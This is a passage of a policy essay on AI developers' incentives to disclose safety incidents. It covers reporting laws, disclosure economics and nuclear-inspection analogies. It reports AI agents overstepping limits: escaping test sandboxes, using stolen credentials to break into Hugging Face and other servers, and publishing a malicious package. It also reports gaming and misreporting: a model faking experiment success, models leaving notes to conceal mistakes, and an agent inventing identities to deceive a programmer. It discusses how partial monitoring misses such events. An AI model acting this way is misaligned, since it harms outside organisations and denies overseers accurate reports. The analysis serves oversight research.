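# Incentives for AI Developers to Disclose Fully Under Long-Term Verification and Monitoring

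## What AI developers know, and who asks them to disclose it

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They learn things that governments, competitors and customers cannot observe, such as what a new model can do before anyone outside has used it, or what went wrong in recent tests. Governments have begun to demand some of this information, and since 2025 several laws have set deadlines for reporting it. But a company often has a fair idea of whether anyone could discover an omission, so a legal duty to report does not by itself make full disclosure the better choice for the company. The study of disclosure incentives concerns when a developer does better by disclosing everything than by disclosing only part, and how the answer changes when outsiders keep checking its statements for years. Economists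 have studied this question for sellers and regulated firms, and arms-control specialists for states that promise to give up weapons.

### What stays inside the company

In 2024 California's governor asked a group of academics how the state should govern advanced AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which they wrote in response, found "systemic opacity" in key areas of the industry. It listed data acquisition, safety and security practices, testing before release and effects after release among the subjects outsiders lack information about. The list for an inspector is somewhat different and longer.

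Before a release, developers test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. They choose the tests, decide how hard to push the model, and pick which results to publish. Outsiders can run their own tests on the released product, but only with its safeguards switched on, and they never see the earlier versions. Incidents are even harder for outsiders to observe. If a model misbehaves during testing, the only record may be a few log files and the memories of the people on shift.

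Developers use some models internally for a while before releasing them, and never release others. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), cites evidence that internal models can cross dangerous capability thresholds before the public has access to them. Its main concern is models that do AI research themselves. Whether such research will make AI progress accelerate out of control or stall is disputed, and the evidence is in what the blueprint calls "internal deployments that developers are incentivized to keep private."

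Training runs and computing capacity are partly visible to outsiders. An analyst can estimate the size of a data center from its power supply, but cannot tell from it what the chips computed. This matters legally because most of the new rules apply only above a threshold of computation. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward) along with the original run. The developer keeps that tally, so a company near the threshold holds, to a degree, the information that decides whether the law covers it.

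The last item is the safety shortcut, such as an evaluation that a team skipped to meet a launch date or a monitor that somebody turned off because it slowed the work. Shortcuts leave almost no trace in the finished model. ARI notes that outside tests can reveal that a model crossed a danger threshold while its developer did nothing, but discovering that an evaluation never took place requires examining the company's practices.

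### A running example, and the terms it defines

Suppose a developer tests a new model's programming ability on computers that should have no connection to the internet. Three weeks later, an engineer reads the logs and discovers that the model got through a gap in the network filter, found a password in a public code repository, and used it to log in to another company's server. It copied a few files and then returned to its task. The other company didn't notice. The engineer also finds two earlier runs in which the model tried the same thing and failed, and a colleague recalls that the team had loosened the filter to speed up the tests.

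The example is invented, but it resembles an incident that Representative Erin Houchin described when sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. She said in a press release from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan that one of the country's most advanced AI systems had broken out of its developer's testing environment that same week and reached systems it "was never supposed to touch."

*Disclosure* means passing such information to anyone outside the company, such as a regulator, the owner of the server or the public. A *declaration* is one kind of disclosure, a formal statement by the inspected party of what it has and what it has done. The developer might declare, "On March 4 a model under test entered one server belonging to another company. We have closed the gap." This declaration is *correct* if everything it states is true, including the date, the single server and the repair. It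 is not *complete*, which would require leaving nothing out, because it omits the two earlier attempts and the loosened filter.

Whether a declaration is complete depends on what it should cover. The same two sentences would be complete on a form that asked only about successful intrusions. *Full disclosure* is more demanding, because it means telling the inspector everything relevant, including what the inspector did not know to ask for, which in this case includes the loosened filter. *Concealment* means knowingly leaving out relevant information. If nobody at the company had opened the logs of the two failed attempts, the declaration would still be incomplete, but the company would not have concealed the attempts. An inspector who finds those logs a year later sees the same omission in either case and has to work out whether it was concealment.

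*Verification* means checking a declaration against evidence that the declarant does not control. The developer's own logs are weak evidence because the developer could have edited them. The login records of the company that owns the server are better. An inspector can use them to confirm the intrusion that the developer declared, but not to rule out one at another firm that nobody has thought to ask. In general, an inspector can check item by item whether a declaration is correct, but checking whether it is complete requires searching for things that may not exist. *Monitoring* is verification that continues over time, through sensors, records, resident staff or repeated visits. A sealed recorder on the test network's outgoing traffic, read by the inspector every week, would have shown the connection in March even if the developer had filed nothing.

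### Who must report what

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies that sell general-purpose models with "systemic risk," which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A code of practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply, specifies the deadlines. California's SB 53 was the first American state law of this type. New York followed with the RAISE Act, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* records that a frontier model safety bill then passed in Illinois. The table lists these alongside the federal bill, the voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026, and ARI's proposal for confidential filings.

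| Instrument | What the developer reports | To whom | How fast | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Serious incidents; under the code, also a safety framework and a report on each model | The European Commission's AI Office | Under the Act, "without undue delay"; under the code, a first incident report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Duties in force since August 2025, with Commission enforcement since August 2026 |
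| California SB 53 | Critical safety incidents; summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments for internal use | The state Office of Emergency Services | 15 days for incidents, 24 hours (to an authority such as the police) if death or serious injury is imminent; summaries every three months or on another reasonable schedule | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety incidents | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Signed; takes effect January 1, 2027 |
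| Illinois SB 315 | A safety framework | The public | Standing publication | Apparently one of the three state statutes that ARI counts as enacted |
| FRONTIER Act | Critical safety incidents; summaries of risk from internal use; a public report on each new model | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | 72 hours for incidents, 24 hours (to law enforcement) if death or serious injury is imminent; summaries every three months unless the parties agree otherwise | Bill in committee, under revision |
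| White House accord | Public milestones center on internal controls, an external auditor and board review | Mainly the company's own board | Steps due by December 31, 2026 and January 31, 2027 | Voluntary |
| ARI blueprint | Measures of how far AI has taken over the company's AI research | A federal regulator, in confidence | Quarterly, and within four business days of a material change | Proposal |

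The definitions of what a developer must report matter more than the deadlines. SB 53 counts a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the same condition applies to the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Nobody was harmed in the running example, so the developer could conclude that it doesn't have to report the incident to California, unless the model also deceived the developer in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

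The FRONTIER Act drops the injury condition. Its four triggers are unauthorized access to, modification of or theft of model weights; harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized; loss of control of the model; and deception by the model that subverts its developer's controls outside a test designed to provoke it, in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a forum post on the bill, notes that three of the four require no harm, and that the drafters cut the reporting time from 15 days in an earlier draft to 72 hours. The bill does widen what developers must report, but its list of definitions does not include "loss of control." It is unclear whether the term would cover a model that got past a filter, read files on a stranger's server and then returned to its assigned task, and the developer's lawyers would be the first to decide.

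In Europe, the example would fit best under the code's five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. But the AI Act's duties apply to models that a company places on the EU market, so they may not cover an intrusion by a model still in testing.

All these deadlines also start when the developer learns of the incident. Under the FRONTIER Act, the 72 hours begin when a developer "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. In the example, nobody read the logs for three weeks, and the 72 hours had not begun by then, so a company that reads its logs less often has fewer incidents to report.

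ARI's proposal seeks a different kind of information. It is modeled on American securities law, under which listed companies file quarterly accounts and report important events within days. The filings would rest on quantities that an examiner could audit, such as the share of computing power that the company devotes to autonomous work by AI systems and the share of those systems' output that a human reviews. Figures that the developer can only estimate for itself would supplement these. The regulator would keep the filings confidential, apart from a public summary on safety, evaluation and oversight.

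### What is in force, and who checks it

As of early December 2026, the United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, and it was still pending before the House Committee on Energy and Commerce in September (LegiScan, 2026, *US HB9925*). OpenAI supports the bill's requirement for independent audits but has not endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

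As introduced, the bill would have stopped states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On November 19 Trahan published a summary of a new version that would let stricter state laws survive (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that the rewrite would also widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. The November elections gave Democrats control of both chambers from January, and they have signaled that their oversight will cover AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents. A committee with subpoena power may therefore ask for incident records before any federal statute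 requires them.

The White House accord has moved faster but calls for different measures. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists them as internal controls, audits and board oversight, all voluntary, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* adds that the White House was considering whether to give them legal force. On December 3, officials met the signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) and announced a timetable. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by December 31, to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, and to "aim" for a meeting of an independent board committee by that date. The controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical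 systems in unexpected ways," which describes the running example almost exactly. But the milestones CNA lists don't require a company to tell the government or the server's owner when a model does so.

Verification is more limited than the table might suggest. In Europe, the AI Office can demand documents and run its own evaluations of a model, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026, but the office is not required to check any given incident report. California's Office of Emergency Services receives reports, but SB 53 does not require an outside audit of them. New York's requirements have not taken effect, and the accord's auditors will have few results before 2027.

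An executive order of June 2026 lets federal officials examine a covered model themselves for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to other trusted partners, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. A May draft had allowed up to 90 days. This access lets officials test a developer's claims about what a model can do, but it would not help them learn that the same model had entered someone's server in March.

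The FRONTIER Act would go further than any U.S. federal requirement now in force. Large developers would need a yearly outside audit, and the very largest would need continuing assessment by a licensed organization with access to unredacted records, staff and systems. But the yearly audit would test whether a company has followed its own published safety framework. That framework must explain how the company identifies and responds to incidents, so an auditor might well find an unreported one, though no clause on the yearly audit requires the auditor to look for one. The Under Secretary would have to "review" every incident report from a developer, which is not the same as comparing it with independent evidence.

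### How a company differs from a state

Much of the experience with long-running inspection comes from arms control, where the inspected party is a country, and it applies only in part to companies. Inspectors enter a country with its consent, and no court can force entry if it refuses. A developer answers to the courts wherever it does business. A judge can order it to produce its logs, and under the FRONTIER Act the Attorney General could seek an injunction as well as a fine. Flat refusal is therefore a much weaker option for a company. Unlike a country, however, a company can train its next model abroad or keep a product out of a strict market. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, warned at the panel that Keith covered that some services might withdraw from states where compliance becomes too difficult. Engineers who resign take their knowledge of the loosened filter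 with them, often to a competitor. A secret that many people share is therefore hard to keep for years, which gives management a reason to tell fewer people. Developers that rent computing from cloud providers also leave records with those firms, giving inspectors evidence that a closed military site would not. A country fears that inspectors will pass military secrets to an enemy, while a developer has to fear both that a competitor will learn its training methods and that the competitor will soon use its incident reports in sales pitches.

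## Why developers withhold information when nobody checks

A developer has a reason to keep quiet about incidents if it expects competitors to use its reports in sales pitches. Economists have argued that such a company will still publish almost everything it knows, even without a law or inspector, as long as customers assume that withheld information is unfavorable. But this argument works only for some kinds of information, and it fails worst for incidents.

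### Unravelling

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Sanford Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Paul Milgrom, 1981) both consider a seller who knows a product's quality and a buyer who doesn't. The seller can keep quiet but can't lie, because the buyer can check any claim. Publishing is free, and the buyer knows the seller has the information.

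Suppose every developer runs the same safety test and gets a score between 0 and 1, with all scores equally likely. Customers pay more for models they expect to score higher. If nobody published, customers would expect 0.5 from everyone, so every developer scoring above 0.5 would gain by publishing. Customers would then work out that the silent developers score between 0 and 0.5, or 0.25 on average, which gives those above 0.25 a reason to publish too. Once they do, the average among the silent developers falls to 0.125. Economists call this process unravelling, and it stops only at the developer with the worst possible score, who has nothing to gain by publishing.

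In this account, each developer publishes because customers would otherwise assume it is worse than it is, so disclosure doesn't depend on developers being honest by temperament.

### When outsiders cannot tell whether a result exists

Ronald Dye showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) that unravelling stops early if some sellers have no information and cannot prove it. A developer that stays silent may then be hiding a bad score, or it may never have run the test.

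Suppose the probability *h* that a developer holds a result is 0.5. As before, customers start by expecting 0.5 from anyone who is silent, and developers with scores above 0.5 publish. The half of all developers that have no result stay silent, and their quality still averages 0.5. The quarter that hold a score below 0.5 also stay silent, and they average 0.25. The average across both groups is about 0.417, so developers with scores between 0.417 and 0.5 now publish as well. The average then falls to 0.414, and the process ends. A developer with a score of 0.3 does better by staying silent, because customers value silent developers at about 0.41.

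The general solution takes one equation. Let *t* be the score at which a developer gains nothing either way. The average quality of the silent developers must then equal *t*:

*t* = [(1 − *h*) × ½ + *h* × *t* × *t*/2] ÷ [(1 − *h*) + *h* × *t*]

The first term on top stands for the developers without a result, who average ½. The second stands for those who withhold scores between 0 and *t*, which average *t*/2. The lower line is the share of developers that stay silent. Solving for *t* gives

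*t* = √(1 − *h*) ÷ (1 + √(1 − *h*))

| Probability that a developer holds a result (*h*) | Scores that developers withhold | Share of silent developers that are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Below 0.41 | 29% |
| 0.9 | Below 0.24 | 68% |
| 0.99 | Below 0.09 | 90% |
| 1 | None | None |

At *h* = 0.9, only one developer in ten has an innocent reason for silence, but that is enough to let the others hide almost a quarter of their results. Customers may well suspect that a silent developer is hiding something, and they would usually be right, but they can't tell which silent developers have an innocent reason.

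A developer loses this cover if an auditor certifies that it ran the test, even if the auditor does not reveal the score. For that developer *h* becomes 1, so customers read its silence as a low score and unravelling is complete. The auditor has to be in place before the score is known, because a developer that could choose afterwards would ask for a certificate only when it liked the result.

In Dye's model, customers cannot tell whether a silent company lacks information or is withholding it. AI companies already publish some information that helps customers tell the difference, though on a small scale. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they publish about their main models, using 100 criteria. One criterion is whether a company names the outside bodies that evaluated its model before release, which tells customers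 that a result exists. The index also gives credit to a company that admits it lacks a figure and names the party that has it, such as a cloud provider that knows how much energy a training run used.

Incidents are a harder case than test scores. A developer with an excellent score can publish it, which starts the unravelling, but a developer that had no incidents has nothing to publish. Suppose that one developer in five had a break-out last quarter like the one in the running example, where a model under test logged in to a stranger's server. If every developer keeps quiet, customers put the chance of a break-out at 20% for each. A developer that reports its break-out raises its own figure to 100%. The others can announce that they had none, but so can a developer that is lying, and the unravelling never starts because nobody can check such a claim without a search. Changing this calculation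 would take a real chance of discovery or some reward for reporting, such as immunity.

Even when everybody knows that a result exists, some developers will withhold it if publishing would harm them. Robert Verrecchia showed this in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983). Let *D* be the harm from disclosing, in the same units as the score. With *h* = 1, a developer at the threshold *t* is indifferent between publishing, which gets it *t* − *D*, and withholding, which gets it *t*/2, so *t* = 2*D*. If competitors or plaintiffs could use the published result to do damage worth 0.1, developers withhold every score below 0.2.

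### The incentive not to look

A developer also has some control over *h*, because it decides what to test and which logs to read. A duty to publish results can therefore lead it to investigate less. A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell compared disclosure rules for firms in *Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012). Firms have more reason to investigate their products when disclosure is voluntary, since they can advertise good findings and keep bad ones to themselves. Mandatory disclosure gives customers more of the information that firms have, but firms may choose to gather less of it. Either rule can turn out better for customers.

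In the safety test example above, if customers believe that half of all developers hold a result, a developer that quietly runs the test can publish a score above 0.41 and withhold a lower one, in which case customers still value it at 0.41. This gives it 0.59 on average, compared with 0.41 without the test, so it will pay up to about 0.17 for the test. If the law instead requires developers to publish every result, and everyone obeys, customers know that a silent developer has not tested and value it at the average score of 0.5. A developer that tests also gets 0.5 on average, but with more risk, so any cost is a reason to skip the test.

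The calculation leaves out that tests are also useful to the developer. A developer needs to know what its model can do in order to sell it, and faults found early are cheaper to fix. The incentive not to look should therefore be strongest for work that reveals little besides problems, such as searching three-week-old logs for signs of a break-out. Because the reporting deadlines start only when a developer learns of an incident, a manager can also postpone them by assigning the engineers to other work.

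Factories face the same problem when they check their own compliance with pollution rules. In *Environmental Self-Auditing* (2000), Alexander Pfaff and Chris William Sanchirico pointed out that a firm that audits itself produces evidence a regulator can use against it. The law has to give the firm one reason to look for violations and another to fix them. They proposed making the fine depend on how hard the firm had looked. Regulators often can't observe that effort, so Pfaff and Sanchirico suggested using signs of it that regulators can observe: how the violation came to light, and whether the firm disclosed and corrected it.

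A simpler response is to require the testing itself. If the law requires a test by a certain date, a developer without a result by then has broken the law, so the duty to publish no longer gives it a reason to avoid testing. This should work well for tests that a regulator can specify in advance, but less well for tests of dangerous capabilities, where the developer decides how hard to try to elicit those capabilities and a halfhearted attempt produces a reassuring score. Finding incidents means searching records, and a search could always go further, so there is no single test to require. A law could still set the share of activity that a developer must monitor and how quickly somebody must read the alerts.

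### Who spoke first in 2026

In the spring and summer of 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own with software tools) repeatedly got out of their developers' test environments. In *Deviant Machines*, Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) coded 18 incidents for which a primary source, such as a developer's own report or a government investigation, became public between February and September. They think nearly all of these fall outside the definition of a reportable incident in California's SB 53, though they do not offer this as a legal ruling. If they are right, California did not require most of the disclosures below.

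The dates for OpenAI come mainly from its own technical report of August 26. The faulty tests behind Anthropic's incidents went back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). A dash marks an unknown date.

| Developer and event | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the public learned | Who spoke first |
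|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: agents reach the internet against the rules and use strangers' Hugging Face tokens | May 26 | A team saw disallowed internet access around May 26 | August 26 | OpenAI |
| OpenAI: agents take administrator control of an internal package server | June 26 to July 4 | First alert June 27; extent clear July 5 | August 26 | OpenAI, which had told the software's vendor on July 6 |
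| OpenAI: agents break into Hugging Face | July 11 to 13 | July 20 | July 16 | Hugging Face; OpenAI followed on July 21 |
| OpenAI (two of three cases): agents probe public data providers, including the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | May 25 to June 21 | — | By the end of September | Transluce, an independent laboratory |
| Anthropic: Claude models reach real systems during three security exercises | From April | By July 30 | July 30 | Anthropic |
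| Anthropic: a fourth case of the same kind | — | By September 9 | September 9 | Anthropic |
| Anthropic and OpenAI: agents take unsanctioned actions in British government tests | July 25 to 28 | — | August 4 | The UK AI Security Institute |
| Google: Gemini 3.1 Pro fakes a successful experiment in a simulation | By July 13 | — | July 13 | Researchers on Anthropic's alignment blog |
| Meta: no case in Lemieux and Abouzeid's inventory | — | — | — | — |

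The break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, is the best-documented case. OpenAI was running a hacking test called ExploitGym on two models, one an internal research model it never meant to release. The models got out of the test environment through a flaw in the package server they were supposed to download software from. They found other people's Hugging Face passwords on the open internet and used them to get into Hugging Face's production systems to look for the answers to the test.

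Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on July 16 without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. On July 20, after a new alert, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and they contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face replied that it had found one of OpenAI's server names during its investigation. OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident the next day.

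The disclosure was fast if measured from July 20, but it came 56 days after the first warning. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several warning signs. A team had seen forbidden internet access around May 26. On June 27, responders traced suspicious network scanning to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the package server as a message board, and the staff on call advised that the run could continue. On July 5, they found that agents had taken over the server. They repaired it, told the vendor about the flaw, and restarted the tests on July 7.

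OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the message board at the time. If so, a company can hold a result in Dye's sense while the people who would have to report it do not. The FRONTIER Act's deadline starts with "reasonable belief," so whose belief counts could be disputed. Under the bill's 72-hour limit, OpenAI would have been three weeks late if the deadline ran from June 27, but would have complied if it ran from July 20.

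The July 21 disclosure is weak evidence of what a developer does when nobody can check, because Hugging Face had already published and had a server name that led to OpenAI. The events of May and June are more informative. Neither was part of the break-in that Hugging Face had announced, so OpenAI could have tried to leave them out, but it described both in August. However, outsiders have little to compare that account with. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, the two research groups that reviewed the incident, to look only at July 7 to 13.

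The public account also grew over time. OpenAI's July 21 statement (2026) presented preliminary findings and dealt with Hugging Face. A July 28 update added that the agents had used four accounts on four other services during the same incident, plus a few more in other tests. The August report added the events of May and June. Lemieux and Abouzeid record that OpenAI was later notifying "dozens of third parties" and expected its review of the logs to take months. Each statement may have been correct when OpenAI made it, but someone who read only the July statements would not have known that the account was incomplete.

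Anthropic's case fits the theory less well. In its most serious incident, a Claude model published a malicious software package that 15 outside machines installed, then used a password from one of them to enter a security company's database. No outsider had spoken publicly about the incidents when Anthropic reported this and two others on July 30, nine days after OpenAI's statement. That statement may have influenced Anthropic's decision. Once customers know that test models do break out and that developers are searching their logs, they have more reason to suspect a developer that stays silent, which in effect raises *h*. Anthropic may also have expected one of the affected organizations to trace the package, or its managers may have thought they owed the public an account. The dates alone don't show why Anthropic reported the incidents.

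A developer that reports an incident first also chooses how to describe it. Anthropic's July report described its incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure," meaning the fault lay more in the test setup than in the model. Lemieux and Abouzeid note that this assessment rested partly on the models' written reasoning that they were in a simulation. In September, Anthropic concluded that this reasoning had been biased towards finding that they were in one. Nobody disputed what the models had done, but for six weeks the public had only the milder explanation of why they did it.

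### How much the developers were watching

When developers "knew" something depends on how much of their own activity they could see. For much of 2026, they could see only a limited part of it. In the training runs behind two of the cases that OpenAI reported, its monitors covered 20% of the samples, according to Lemieux and Abouzeid. In one of these cases, copies of GPT-5.6 Sol had been writing notes for their own later use, with instructions to conceal mistakes. The monitor detected this after six weeks.

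A monitor that checks one run in five at random is likely to catch repeated behavior but miss a single event. It has a 20% chance of seeing something that happens once, a 67% chance if it happens in five separate runs, and an 89% chance if it happens in ten. An intrusion into a stranger's server may happen only once. A developer with this coverage can therefore truthfully say that it knows of no such intrusion, but an outsider learns very little from that statement.

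The runs that led to the Hugging Face break-in had no monitor on the models' reasoning. OpenAI says its earlier monitoring focused more on employees' use of coding agents than on research. It now aims to monitor every workload in which a model has access to tools, and to notify staff within 30 minutes when something concerning surfaces. It estimates that its current monitor would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in, but it made that estimate already knowing what to look for.

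Anthropic's checks were incomplete too. Its offline monitoring does not cover all internal use of its models, and its first scan of old transcripts missed one of the four incidents.

None of this shows that either company limited its monitoring to avoid reporting. Monitoring requires money and computing power, and a research team in a hurry has other priorities. OpenAI has even expanded its monitoring since July, which goes against the incentive because more monitoring means more incidents to explain. But an outsider who sees only a lack of reports can't tell whether a developer limited monitoring to save resources or because it preferred not to know about incidents.

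### What developers publish about their models

Developers can often claim ignorance of incidents, but not of the basic facts about how they built a model. This makes the Foundation Model Transparency Index a useful test of the unravelling argument. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score each company from 0 to 100, with one point for each item it discloses well enough. The latest edition appeared in December 2025, and Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still reported its figures as current in October 2026.

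The average was just under 41, against 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. Wan and colleagues divide the companies into three groups.

| Companies, with individual scores where available | Group average |
|---|---|
| IBM (95), Writer, AI21 Labs (66) | 78 |
| Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek (32), Meta (31), Alibaba (26) | 36 |
| Mistral, Midjourney (14), xAI (14) | 15 |

Companies were most secretive about their training data, the computing power they used, how people use their models, and the effects of that use. A developer knows at least roughly how much computing power a training run took, and its customers know that it knows. For these items *h* is close to 1, so Dye's explanation does not apply. The companies would publish this information if Grossman and Milgrom's conditions held.

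A better explanation is that disclosure can harm the developer. A list of training data can show people that their work was used, and they might sue. Wan and colleagues mention that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle one copyright case. Disclosing how much computing power a developer used also helps competitors estimate how it achieved its results.

Developers also have less reason to disclose if customers don't react to silence. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs sell mainly to other businesses, which can question a supplier before signing a contract. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the four companies of this kind earned about five times as many points as the others for openness about data, computing and other inputs. The pattern is suggestive, but four companies are a small sample. One company that refused to take part argued instead that this sort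 of transparency was inappropriate for firms serving businesses. Another said it did not regard itself as an AI developer, and a third said its team was too busy.

The largest developers have scores near the middle of the range. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all belong to an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, and Wan and colleagues infer that such companies want to avoid standing out for a low rank but gain little from a high one. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* attributes the scores mainly to how much each company chooses to care about transparency, rather than to incentives across the industry. These explanations are compatible, because a company's own preferences matter most when outside pressure is weak. If customers severely punished companies for withholding information, a range of scores from 14 to 95 would probably not persist.

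The drop from 58 to 41 overstates the change in behavior because the researchers made the criteria stricter for 2025. Only 9 of the 100 criteria stayed the same, and 55 were new. But some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of contacted companies that agreed to prepare a report on their own practices also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Anthropic was among those that stopped, so the researchers compiled its report from public documents. Anthropic's score fell by 5 points, OpenAI's by 14 and Meta's by 29.

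A company could score well on the Index without telling the whole truth about its safety. The Index measures whether a company publishes certain kinds of information, including major security incidents, but it cannot detect incidents that the company leaves out. It also scored each company's flagship model as of May 2025, and OpenAI's internal research model, the main culprit in July 2026, was never going to be a flagship. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests whose results it published. A model trained on the test questions can score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure.

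### The cases nobody has disclosed

Any table of incidents leaves out those that nobody found and those that a developer found and concealed. Suppose two developers each had ten break-outs this year. One monitors its research runs, finds eight and publishes them all. The other barely monitors, finds one and says nothing. The public record shows eight incidents for the first developer and none for the second, so a customer who relied on it would choose the second. Google and Meta have short rows in the table above, which could reflect better containment, weaker monitoring or greater secrecy. Google's only case was an experiment in a simulated setting, which researchers reported on a competitor's blog.

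The delays in such a table are also too short on average, because it leaves out incidents that are still secret, which have the longest delays. Later discoveries have already moved some dates earlier. The earliest agent activity that the developers had disclosed dated from the spring. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that Transluce found similar behavior on March 6, and possibly as early as November 2025, in public records of web scans that the developers did not control. Victims also undercount what was stolen. Hugging Face's first automated scan found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that the company later recovered by decoding the attackers' data.

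Broader counts have the same weakness. The AI Incident Database, a public archive, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 the year before, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026). The increase could come from more failures, more use of AI, or more reporting. A separate count by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, has averaged more than 300 incidents a month. That is roughly ten times as many on an annual basis, so how incidents are defined and collected affects the total far more than a year's growth does.

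Insurers want better incident figures because they have to price the risk. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a proposal by insurers and AI researchers, calls for mandatory disclosure of severe incidents and a voluntary, anonymized database like the one NASA runs for aviation. Anonymity would make disclosure less damaging to developers, so they should report some incidents they now keep to themselves, but it would not reveal incidents in logs that nobody reads.

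Estimating how common failures are requires knowing the total number of runs as well as the number that failed. In July, the UK government's AI Security Institute ran 122 trials and found unsanctioned actions in 10 of them, or about 8%. In the worst case, an agent invented several identities to persuade a volunteer programmer to accept malicious code. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking, so the rate does not apply to ordinary use. Lemieux and Abouzeid found no other report on the 2026 incidents that gave the total number of runs.

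## How inspectors test whether a declaration is complete

To check whether a developer that reports eight incidents left out a ninth, an outsider needs the total number of runs, some evidence that the company doesn't control, and a way to follow up when the figures disagree. AI companies have almost never been inspected this way, but the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has spent decades checking whether countries that promised not to build nuclear weapons have declared all their uranium and plutonium.

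### The procedure

A country that signs a comprehensive agreement with the IAEA sends it an initial report listing all its nuclear material and where it is kept. Inspectors compare the list with operating logs, with what other governments know, and with physical evidence such as the composition of waste. They also visit the declared sites to count and measure what is there and to take samples. Hans Blix, then the IAEA's director general, told the UN Security Council that errors in such reports were common and that closer investigation normally cleared them up (IAEA 1993).

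If a discrepancy remains, inspectors ask for more records and for access to places not on the list. They usually try a "transparency visit" first, an informal visit that both sides can describe as voluntary. The agency can also demand a "special inspection," but Kelley (2023), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, counts only two cases, North Korea in 1993 and Romania in 1992, which had admitted its violations and invited the inspectors in. Kelley, who worked as an inspector in South Africa, Iraq and Libya, says the agency is reluctant because such a demand can start a diplomatic crisis. If a country refuses, the agency's board can find it in non-compliance and report it to the Security Council.

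An inspector could follow the same steps in the running example, where the developer has declared one intrusion on March 4. She asks the server's owner for its login records and finds the intrusion logged on that date. Then she asks the developer for a list of every test run since January and compares it with the cloud provider's bills. If the developer lists 380 runs and the bills imply 400, she asks about the other 20. They may have an innocent explanation, such as jobs that crashed at the start.

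### Why omissions are harder to find than errors

An inspector looking for omissions can rarely read everything, so she relies on samples. Suppose the developer carried out 10,000 test runs, and she reads the logs of 300, chosen at random, without finding a break-out. If 100 of the runs had contained one, she would have had about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, so break-outs are probably rarer than that. But if exactly one run contained a break-out, her chance of reading that run's log was only 3%. To raise it to 95%, she would have to read 9,500 logs.

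Sampling also can't reveal runs that are missing from the list. To find those, inspectors look for traces that one activity leaves in another. Natural uranium contains a small share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. An enrichment plant divides the uranium into one part with more of this isotope and another with less, and all the uranium-235 that goes in has to come out somewhere. If 100 kilograms of uranium-235 went in and the declared products and waste contain 92, the country has to explain the other 8, which could be chemical losses, measurement errors or bomb material. Inspectors can learn that something is missing without knowing where it is.

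### South Africa opens its records

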